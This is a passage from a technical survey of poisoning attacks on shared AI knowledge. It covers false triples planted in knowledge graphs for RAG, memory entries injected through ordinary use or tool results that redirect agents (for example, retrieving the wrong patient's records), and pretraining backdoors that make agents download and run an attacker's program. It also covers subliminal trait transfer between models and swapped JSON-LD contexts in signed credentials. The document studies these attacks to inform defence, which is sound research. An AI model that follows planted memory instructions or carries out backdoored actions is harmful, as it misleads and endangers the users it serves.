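The models are often old or small as well. *ToxicRAG* attacks open models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash by default, which Google has since replaced several times. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 13 attacks in which planted texts kept working across more advanced retrieval set-ups, but systems based on Anthropic's Claude resisted them markedly better than others. A success rate measured on PaLM 2 therefore may not hold for a current model.

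Results may also depend on the store's subject matter. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for using several datasets without measuring how subject matter affects how hard an attack is to detect.

### One false relation, several wrong answers

A knowledge graph lets a system answer questions that require several facts. For example, it can find out how to stop a piece of malware by following one relation from the malware to the technique it uses and another from that technique to a countermeasure. A false relation anywhere on such a path can make the answer wrong.

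Tahenni and colleagues replaced 7,230 triples in their speech simulation without targeting any particular lookup. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, show that an attacker needs far fewer false triples when they match the question. They inserted at most 20 triples per question into portions of Freebase that averaged about 4,200 triples, and deleted nothing. Every inserted triple used entities and relations already in the graph. In one example, a single false link between Manchester and England leads a system to say that the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in the United Kingdom.

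They tested four retrieval systems on a set of 1,628 questions, scoring answers by F1:

| System | F1 before | F1 after | Top-ranked answer was one the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 18.9% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 63.9 | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | 15.0% |

Twenty randomly altered triples lowered RoG's score by only three points, so most of the attack's effect came from the choice of triples. In the two systems that Zhao and colleagues examined in detail, the retriever fetched false triples for more than 90% of questions, but the model often did not use them. RoG was affected most, perhaps because one specially trained model both plans the search and writes the answer, whereas GCR leaves the final choice to a separate general-purpose model. However, changing the model that writes RoG's answers gave little protection. With GPT-4,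 RoG's F1 still fell from 61.3 to 37.3.

In many systems, the attacker cannot edit the graph directly. GraphRAG, a widely used design, uses a language model to extract entities and relations from ordinary documents, so an attacker has to plant a document and hope the model extracts the false relation. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphRAG under Fire* that this makes the older attack less effective. The extraction may drop the false claim, and the retriever favours entities with many connections, while a newly planted entity has few.

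They then designed an attack for graphs. Suppose several questions depend on the fact that the Stuxnet malware uses a technique called DLL injection. The attacker plants text saying that Stuxnet now uses a different technique, along with further relations that give the new technique more connections. The system then gives wrong answers to questions about how to detect Stuxnet and how to stop it. Each planted relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average.

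| Subject of the questions | Planted answers, ordinary retrieval | Planted answers, GraphRAG | Planted relations, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

These success rates count any wrong answer, so they may include questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. The victim model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. The size of the store again mattered little. Using the whole collection of general-knowledge documents instead of a quarter of it lowered the success rate only from 92.5% to 89.2%.

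Two other studies also found that using a graph changes how attacks work but doesn't prevent them. *KEPo* (2026) found that the success of conventional attacks fell by up to 80% on GraphRAG, and presented an attack adapted to it. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) altered existing documents instead of adding new ones. Changing less than 0.05% of the text broke up the extracted graph and cut answer accuracy from 95% to 50%. A second attack, aimed at particular answers, succeeded more than 93% of the time.

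*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that each graph attack has had its own test set-up and definition of success, so these attacks should not be ranked by their percentages.

### Poisoning a memory through ordinary use

Documents in a retrieval store usually come from outside, but an agent writes much of its memory itself. An attacker may therefore be able to plant an entry just by using the agent, as in *ShadowMerge*. In their version of this attack, MINJA, Dong and colleagues assume that all users of an agent share one memory, from which the agent fetches past requests as examples to follow.

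In one test, the attacker wanted a medical agent to return patient B's records whenever somebody asked about patient A. The attacker sent ordinary-looking requests about patient A and added a claim that the data had moved to patient B. The agent followed the claim and stored each request with its own reasoning. Over several requests, the attacker shortened the claim until the stored requests looked normal. When another user later asked about patient A, the agent retrieved these stored requests and repeated their reasoning.

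Across three types of agent, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim produced the error the attacker intended. In these tests, which used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the second figure ranged from 57% for patient records to 99% for a shopping agent. The memories were small, as the medical agent began with four records and the others with none. For the medical and shopping tests, Dong and colleagues then mixed 15 attack requests with 50 genuine ones, none of which concerned the victim, so the attacker wrote more than a fifth of the memory.

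Adding unrelated records weakened the attack only in some cases. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of genuine requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% against patient records, but only from 98.9% to 97.8% against the shopping agent. They suggest that patient requests are short and similar in form, so genuine ones displace the planted records more easily.

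Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested what happens when the memory also holds genuine records about the victim. They gave a medical agent six existing records, two of which concerned the same patient:

| Model | Success with an empty memory | Success with six genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | 0% |

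Doubling the number of attack requests from two to four made little difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the fall occurred because genuine records mostly displaced the planted ones. Llama still accepted nearly every planted instruction but used the correct patient's data, probably because the genuine examples showed how to do so. The test was small, covering 50 wordings of the attack against a single pair of patients, and its retriever compared spelling instead of meaning. Still, the results suggest that a few relevant records can protect an agent better than a hundred unrelated ones.

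That protection is weakest where an agent has the fewest records. If a patient, supplier or colleague is new, the agent has no earlier records about them to compete with a planted one.

### Tests on current agents

Recent tests measure the stages of an attack separately. *MemSecBench* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful only if the false entry stays in memory, the agent recalls it, the entry influences the agent and the intended harm follows. Success rates can differ widely between these stages.

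*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tried to plant false memories in assistants through their public web pages. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These cases were chosen from attacks that had already worked in the main experiments, so the figures show that the attacks carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new attempt would work. Storing the memory was also only the first stage of the attack. In the main experiments, when the later request was closely related to the false memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41–74% of cases if the aim was to change the model's answers and in 3–66% if the aim was to make an agent take an action. For unrelated requests, success never exceeded 5%.

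In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to a tool's result, such as an email the agent had opened, and then let the agent carry on with a long series of ordinary tasks. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For the second column, another model had refined the instruction to suit each memory system.

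| Memory system | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Memory already holding about 48 genuine conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because those runs also mixed four kinds of work, and an instruction about banking is less likely to affect a travel booking. Even in mixed work, though, every system did better with the earlier conversations than without them. Letta's rate fell from about 15% to zero.

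An attack that rarely succeeds on a single task can still succeed in many runs. Memora followed the attacker's instruction on only about one task in twenty after the genuine conversations, but did so at least once in 45% of its runs. One success may be enough for the attacker if the instruction is to send invoices to a false address.

Four of the five memory systems stored some version of the plain instruction in at least 97% of runs. Mem0 stored it in only 61%, perhaps because it stores facts extracted from each session and the extraction can drop the instruction. The other four differed widely in how often they retrieved it later. A-MEM, which searches whole notes, retrieved it in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti retrieved it in only 33% because it searches for short facts extracted from each session, which can omit the instruction even when the full text is still in the store.

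An agent that acts on a planted entry may record what it did in memory, creating a second entry with the same effect. With the refined instruction, A-MEM fetched at least one of these later entries in 63% of the tasks where it fetched any poisoned material. Deleting only the original entry would therefore not clean the memory.

The amount of genuine material still varies widely between studies, so comparing success rates without accounting for it is misleading. MINJA's agents began with at most four records, whereas *MemPoison* (2026) started each agent with 2,000 genuine entries and added one poisoned entry in a single exchange.

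### Several agents reading one memory

When several agents read the same store, a false entry planted there pushes all their answers in the same direction. The agents may still disagree, but because they share this bias, consulting more of them gives less protection than it would if each had a separate source.

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested an attack on the shared memory of teams of three GPT-5.4-nano agents. The agents debate each question for two rounds. If the team answers correctly, the system saves the debate in shared memory and shows similar past debates to the whole team before later questions. One agent is malicious. It helps the team solve an early question but includes a false claim about a later question in its reply, and the system saves the claim with the rest of the successful debate.

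The experiment compared giving the team the false claim as a message during the later debate, as a saved record, or both. An attack succeeded if the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's chosen one. The three columns on the right show results for questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and medicine.

| Type of memory | How the team received the claim | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
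|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Message only | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Basic | Saved record only | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Basic | Both | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Managed (G-Memory) | Message only | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |
| Managed (G-Memory) | Saved record only | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| Managed (G-Memory) | Both | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |

With the basic memory, the saved record was several times as effective as the message, even though the malicious agent was absent from the later debate. Ahn and Chang argue that the claim is more credible because it appears to be the team's own successful experience. That may be part of the explanation, but all the agents also saw the record before the debate began, and the attacker had up to three chances to plant it. With the managed memory, which selects and organises what it keeps, the message worked better than the record on TruthfulQA.

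Breaking the attack into stages explains most of the difference between the two memories. For MMLU-Pro with the basic memory, the system saved the claim in 98.8% of cases, fetched it in 86.6% of those, and the team followed it in 38.0% of those, which multiply to the 32.5% in the table. On the other two sets, the team followed fetched claims more than 80% of the time. Ahn and Chang suggest that agents resist better when they can work out the answer themselves, as they often can on MMLU-Pro. The managed memory fetched the claim only 51–58% of the time.

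These conditions favour an attacker because the memory covered only ten earlier questions and the malicious agent had the target question in advance.

A false entry can also spread from a private memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent writes an entry to its own memory, the system later promotes it to a shared store, and another agent fetches it during a different task. The two agents do not need to exchange any messages, so a monitor that reads only their messages would miss the connection.

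Group discussion can produce lasting errors even without a store. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested 13 models in group discussions and found that all of them, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, sometimes accepted false memories from the group. In some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false memory persisted afterwards.

### When only one agent's memory changes

A mismatch arises when agents keep separate memories and an attacker alters only one of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a harmless version of the resulting error, in which one agent tells another to "set the counter" and the receiver sets a different counter from the one the sender meant. Almost no experiments have caused this kind of misreading by tampering with a memory.

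MINJA comes closest to the missing experiment, although its sender is a person. The user asks for patient A's records and the request arrives intact, but the agent's altered memory makes it act as if the user had asked for patient B's. The user doesn't share the agent's false belief about where the data is, so they interpret the same request differently. The missing experiment would replace the user with a second agent that has its own, unaltered memory.

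Agents that share one store can accidentally end up working from different information. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that when many agents read and write a store at the same time, some may act on outdated versions, as happens in any database with several copies.

Two other experiments show what happens after agents' knowledge has diverged. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) kept the receiver's evidence fixed and changed only the message from another agent. When the receiver would have answered correctly without a message, a wrong message changed its answer up to 32% of the time. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers checked, the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer. The receiver didn't misread these messages, but the experiment shows how a mismatch can turn into shared error when an agent with an altered memory sends a wrong conclusion and an agent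 with correct evidence adopts it.

In the other experiment, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts, such as different revenue figures for the same company and year, in collections of legal documents. There was no attacker. Either one agent read the documents and wrote a report, or several worker agents each read some of the documents and a lead agent wrote the report from their summaries. The averages cover GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

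| Share of conflicts | One agent | Lead with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found both figures in the documents | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the agent writing the report | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| The report pointed out the conflict | 16.2% | 13.2% |

The workers found more of the conflicting figures than the single agent did, but their summaries often left one out. When one worker had read both figures, the team pointed out 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, the team pointed out only 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. An attacker who altered one worker's documents would create this second kind of conflict, and the lead would probably never see both versions.

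## Experiments on tampered foundation models used as shared priors

A foundation model spreads its knowledge across billions of numerical weights, so nobody can find and delete a false entry as they could in a memory or a knowledge graph. Endpoints that run the same model also share anything an attacker has put in its weights. In one study, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested, though it only made them write gibberish. Backdoors that carry out harmful actions have needed far more poisoned text. In other experiments, lists of numbers generated by one model changed the preferences of another model with the same starting point, but usually had much less effect on models with a different one.

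### What a model adds to decoding

A receiver can use a language model to choose between possible readings of a noisy signal, or to fill in text that never arrived. Yue and colleagues tested both uses on English sentences.

For the first use, their most effective scheme alternates between an error-correcting decoder and a language model. The decoder partially recovers the text, the model predicts the characters from the result, and the decoder runs again with those predictions as extra evidence. This reached an error rate of one block in a thousand at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8 decibels. The decoder alone needed 6.2 decibels, more than twice the signal power. Compressing the text and using the saved bits for a stronger code removed much of this difference, but still required 1.2 decibels more than the scheme with the model.

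For the second use, the transmitter splits a sentence into four segments and encodes each one separately. If a segment fails, the model fills it in from the neighbouring segments. At 0 decibels, the repaired sentences had an average similarity in meaning of 0.70 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. A single long code of the same total length scored 0.04, because one failure ruined the whole sentence. However, a repaired sentence may still score well despite a serious error, if it gets only a negation or a number wrong.

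The code can constrain the model's guesses. In one version, the model generates several repairs, and the receiver re-encodes each and keeps the one closest to the received signal. This rejects an invented phrase if the signal contradicts it and a better candidate is on the list, but a tampered model could leave the correct phrase off the list. Yue and colleagues also suggest requesting a retransmission when the decoded text looks implausible, but a tampered model would probably rate its false reading as plausible.

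Alternating between decoder and model creates a further risk, that the receiver counts the model's prior more than once. Suppose the signal favours the correct reading by 4 to 1 and a bad prior favours the wrong one by 2 to 1. If the receiver counts the prior once, the correct reading wins by 2 to 1. If it counts the prior as new evidence in each of three rounds, the prior favours the wrong reading by 8 to 1, and that reading wins by 2 to 1. Conventional iterative decoders avoid this by subtracting what each part has already contributed. Yue and colleagues explain that a foundation model can't do this subtraction, so errors in the prior can grow from round to round. They propose giving the model less weight when it is unsure, which would not help against a model that is confidently wrong.

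They did not test a tampered model, but they list ordinary mismatch as an open problem. The receiver's model is never identical to the true source of the messages, and it predicts from text that the channel has already damaged. Existing theory gives a formula for the loss from a fixed, known error in the prior, but not for the loss from a prior learned by a neural network.

### How many documents plant a backdoor

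Foundation models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that text an attacker would have to write to poison a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest experiments of this kind at the time.

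The experiment used 72 models trained from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, except for some of the smaller ones, which got half or double that amount. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was for the model to write gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

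Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text the models wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

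Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this would have been about 155,000 documents of this length. The attacker still has to get 250 documents past the filters that developers apply to web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

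The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for hidden tool calls by agents, but the attack needed many more poisoned examples. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

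The rule does not hold for every kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour a person, country or religion without any trigger. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples. A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to undo the backdoor, while every clean example works against a general preference.

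### From gibberish to harmful actions

A receiver that suddenly writes gibberish is easy to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not show that so few documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a much larger model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could make an agent do something more harmful, namely download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to train them as command-line agents. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might supply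 without the attacker doing anything.

| Model size | Success with a file path as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a request counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the harmful command, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

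Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When they reduced this to 2,500, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. They did not test the file-path trigger at that level. The two studies define success differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the amount of poison needed depends strongly on the behaviour.

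The wording of the poisoned documents also affected how often the attack worked. In one design, the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. In the other, ordinary-looking technical notes stated as fact that the trigger calls for that command. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the technical notes succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the imitation conversations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training teaches the agent how to use its tools without correcting what it believes about the trigger. Their attack resembles ontology manipulation in that the attacker plants a false rule and the agent acts on it.

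An earlier experiment also planted false beliefs. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which summarises a US research programme on backdoors, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text was enough for attacks that manipulated beliefs, produced gibberish or stole prompts to survive later training. Attempts to disable a model's refusals were less durable.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Later results conflict. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.0% of requests before preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people prefer, and on 91.3% afterwards.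 But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had entered during fine-tuning. That backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which preference training taught them not to do. The preference data had little to do with running commands, which may be why Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived.

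### Subliminal learning

Poisoned documents contain some form of the behaviour the attacker wants. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that appear unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

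The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. When a student based on Qwen, a family of open models, trained on numbers from an OpenAI model, its preference for the target animal stayed close to zero. Cloud and colleagues also argued mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

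In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training another Qwen model on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

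They also transferred a backdoor that made the teacher reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists, along with its probabilities for each possible next token, replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none of the others. Those probabilities carry more information than the numbers alone. When students learned from just the numbers, the effect peaked at 17.0% and required 50 times as many lists.

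### Why the common base matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect by a steering vector, a set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Instructing a teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student learns to write similar numbers by acquiring a similar vector, and a preference for cats comes with it. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

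Different base models represent the same concept with different vectors, much as Moschella and colleagues' separately trained networks placed the same digits at different points. Numbers that carry a Qwen model's "cat" vector therefore may not push another model towards cats. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector for a trait helped it predict text from a copy of itself with that trait, but helped much less reliably with another model's text.

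Their account may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained the best single steering vector they could find for letter counting, and it reached only 48.8%. It also failed on every count above the training range, while the student got 11.1% of those right.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust subliminal learning is. They attributed it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect rose and then fell as the add-on grew, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the rise and fall came from unsuitable learning rates. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-on gave the strongest effect. A student with this add-on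 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained on the same data. Training all the weights can also transfer a trait, but it needs far more examples.

Nief and colleagues also found that one student model, trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions were present and in 12.9% when they were absent. The effect therefore depended on text that appeared in both training and use, as well as on a common base.

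The common base is not strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student shared. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students. The first four rows use Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

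| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

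Transfer was therefore much stronger within one model, but it also occurred between different models. Some of the transfer came from how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, lists that matched only these frequencies kept 40–92% of the same-model effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language, so it may overstate the risk in practice.

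The attack in *Phantom Transfer* spreads between models more easily because it uses ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues had a Gemma model write short answers to everyday instructions while favouring a chosen subject, then filtered out every recognisable reference to that subject. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, a Qwen model trained on the answers gave his name in 96% of its replies to questions about its favourites, while a newer Gemma model did so in 6%. When it was Catholicism, the figures were 12% for the Qwen model and 38% for the Gemma model, so models from the teacher's family were not consistently more susceptible. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify. The preference therefore probably spread through the meaning of the text, which any model could learn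 from.

### Messages that work only on a related model

Subliminal learning shows that the effect of data can depend on what the model that generated it and the model trained on it have in common. A filter for suspicious words finds nothing in a list of numbers. Testing the list on an unrelated model may also make it look safe when it isn't, because that model may not respond to it. A safety test would have to train a copy of the model meant to receive the data.

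These experiments do not demonstrate an attack on a communication link. The researchers changed the student's weights by training it on thousands of lists of numbers. An agent that receives one such list in a message does not change its weights, and no result described here shows that reading the list would have the same effect. An attacker would need to know or guess the victim's base model and get the victim to train on the attacker's data. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and do not estimate how often such transfer happens in commercial training.

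Subliminal learning also works without anyone tampering with the base model. The base model makes the transfer possible, but the new trait comes from the teacher's data. In a poisoned foundation model, by contrast, the harmful behaviour is present before the endpoints exchange anything.

### One tampered model or two different ones

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that a breach of a foundation model has greater consequences because many applications depend on it. Endpoints built on one poisoned model can all inherit its backdoor, which is common corruption. Asking several of these endpoints for a second opinion then gives little protection, as with agents that read one memory. If three endpoints have unrelated flaws and each misreads one message in a hundred, all three misread the same message about once in a million. If they share a backdoor that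 always responds to its trigger, one triggered message misleads all three. Signatures would confirm that each endpoint has the developer's model, but not that the developer's training text was clean.

The endpoints may not stay identical. One company might give its copy preference training that removes the backdoor, while another trains its copy only on technical tasks, which leaves it in place. The two copies would then interpret a triggered message differently, turning the shared corruption into a mismatch. Results conflict on whether later training removes backdoors, so either outcome is possible. None of these studies trained several descendants of one poisoned model in different ways and then had them communicate.

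Fine-tuning or a silent update can also leave two endpoints with different models, even if both began with the same clean one. The consequences depend on how the link uses the model. If only the receiver uses it, to help with decoding, the transmitter has no copy that could differ, and a poor update mainly makes the receiver worse at handling noise. If both ends use the model for lossless compression, even a small difference can destroy the message, as happened when two laptops ran the same model, though a checksum would catch that failure.

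A transmitter that uses its model to give important words extra protection falls between these cases. The receiver needs the locations of the extra bits. If it computes them with its own updated model, it may assign the bits to the wrong words, and decoding will probably fail visibly. Sending the protection pattern explicitly avoids the problem, but Yue and colleagues note that this uses some of the link's capacity.

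An update can also change what a model learns from the same data. Tang and colleagues compared versions of one Pythia model saved at different points during pretraining. Numbers generated by a teacher based on the 85,000-step version had more effect on later versions than on the 85,000-step version itself. Testing those numbers on the older version would therefore underestimate their effect after the update.

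Using unrelated base models at different endpoints would reduce the risk that one poisoned model affects them all. It would also bring back the incompatible representations that semantic equalizers and anchors are designed to correct, at least where endpoints exchange internal vectors. Endpoints that exchange ordinary text avoid most of that problem, but their messages are longer.

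## Reported cases in deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose their own victims and gave themselves access to the shared knowledge. Reports from real systems are fewer and less precise. In the clearest real attempts, companies have used links on their websites to try to make AI assistants remember and recommend them. Researchers have also found flaws in deployed software that let someone change what a signed statement appears to say without breaking the signature. The public evidence on tools that change after a user approves them comes mainly from demonstrations.

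### How a signed record can change its meaning

JSON-LD is a data format in which short field names stand for full web addresses, each identifying one concept. A part of the document called the context maps the names to the addresses, or links to a file on the web that does. The sender and receiver don't have to be AI systems, but the context serves the same purpose as the ontologies described earlier.

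The World Wide Web Consortium uses JSON-LD for verifiable credentials, which are signed digital versions of documents such as driving licences. Under its Data Integrity specification, software can replace every field name with its full address and sign the resulting statements. The signature covers these statements, not the document's text, so two documents that look different can carry the same valid signature.

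Suppose an issuer signs a record about a 17-year-old who has a job. In the issuer's context, "over18" stands for address A, the concept of being an adult, and "employed" stands for address B, the concept of having a job. The 17-year-old, who holds the record, swaps the two addresses in the context and also swaps the two answers:

| | Issuer's record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Context | over18 = A, employed = B | over18 = B, employed = A |
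| Fields | over18: no, employed: yes | over18: yes, employed: no |
| Statements that the signature covers | A: no, B: yes | A: no, B: yes |
| What a program finds under "over18" | No | Yes |

The signature is still valid, because the issuer did sign those statements. A program that looks up "over18" without reading the context will treat the holder as an adult. The mismatch is inside a single receiver, where the code that checks the signature uses the altered context and the code that makes the decision assumes the original one.

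Swapping only the addresses would fail. The unchanged fields would expand to "A: yes" and "B: no", which the issuer never signed.

However, that protection depends on timing. In a 2021 exchange on a W3C mailing list, Patel-Schneider described how someone could change a context file on the web after a program checks the signature but before it extracts the data. The program would then read "A: yes" from a record that had just passed with "A: no". Sporny, an editor of the W3C specifications, replied that correct software prevents this by loading such contexts only from vetted local copies and taking data only from the verified result, which cannot change afterwards.

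### The dispute over the W3C design

On 8 May 2024, MATTR, a credential software company, privately warned the specification's editors that an attacker could swap fields in this way. Tobias Looker published the details in June in *Multiple significant security vulnerabilities in the design of data integrity* (tplooker, 2024). The examples swapped a person's first name with their middle name, and their employment status with their over-18 status.

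Looker described two weaknesses. The more basic one is that the signature does not cover the context. The other concerns the order of contexts when a document lists several. MATTR's *Tamper proofing*, a guide to the company's own product, describes a "last term wins" rule, under which the later of two definitions applies, so an attacker might change a definition just by adding a context to the end of the list. JSON-LD lets authors mark terms as protected against this, but the protection does not extend to terms that a context defines through a catch-all rule rather than individually.

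The editors replied that both weaknesses were the same attack, which worked only because MATTR's test program trusted the attacker's context. One line of the program added that context to its approved list. When the editors removed the line, the signature check failed. They compared a context to a version number, which software has to recognise before it can interpret the rest of a document.

Looker answered that a signature is meant to reduce what a receiver must trust in advance. Other signed formats require only the signer's public key and let the receiver discard a tampered message before interpreting it, but this format also requires trustworthy copies of every context the issuer might use.

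As the editors correctly say, the swap fails against a receiver that accepts only one exact context for each kind of record. But W3C expects that some digital wallets, which hold credentials from any issuer, may have to load unfamiliar contexts from the web. A wallet that did so and skipped the later checks would be as vulnerable to the swap as MATTR's test program.

Looker also raised a harder case, in which a receiver handles many kinds of credential and keeps one list of trusted contexts for all of them. An attacker could then substitute a context that the receiver trusts for a different purpose. The editors said that the signature would fail. In the two-field record, however, it would remain valid if the other trusted context swapped the meanings of the two names, because the expanded statements would be identical. Few legitimate contexts would do that, and a receiver that accepts each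 kind of credential only with its own context would reject the substitute anyway.

### The remedy

W3C now requires applications to validate the context after they verify the signature. The standard procedure compares the document's context with the one the application was written for. It also checks for additional contexts nested in the document, and for context files that differ from an approved copy or its digest, a short fingerprint of the file. If it finds a difference, the application either rejects the document or translates it into its own context. Translation would turn the altered record's "A: no" back into "over18: no". Applications may instead use an equally protective method, such as loading contexts only from approved local copies.

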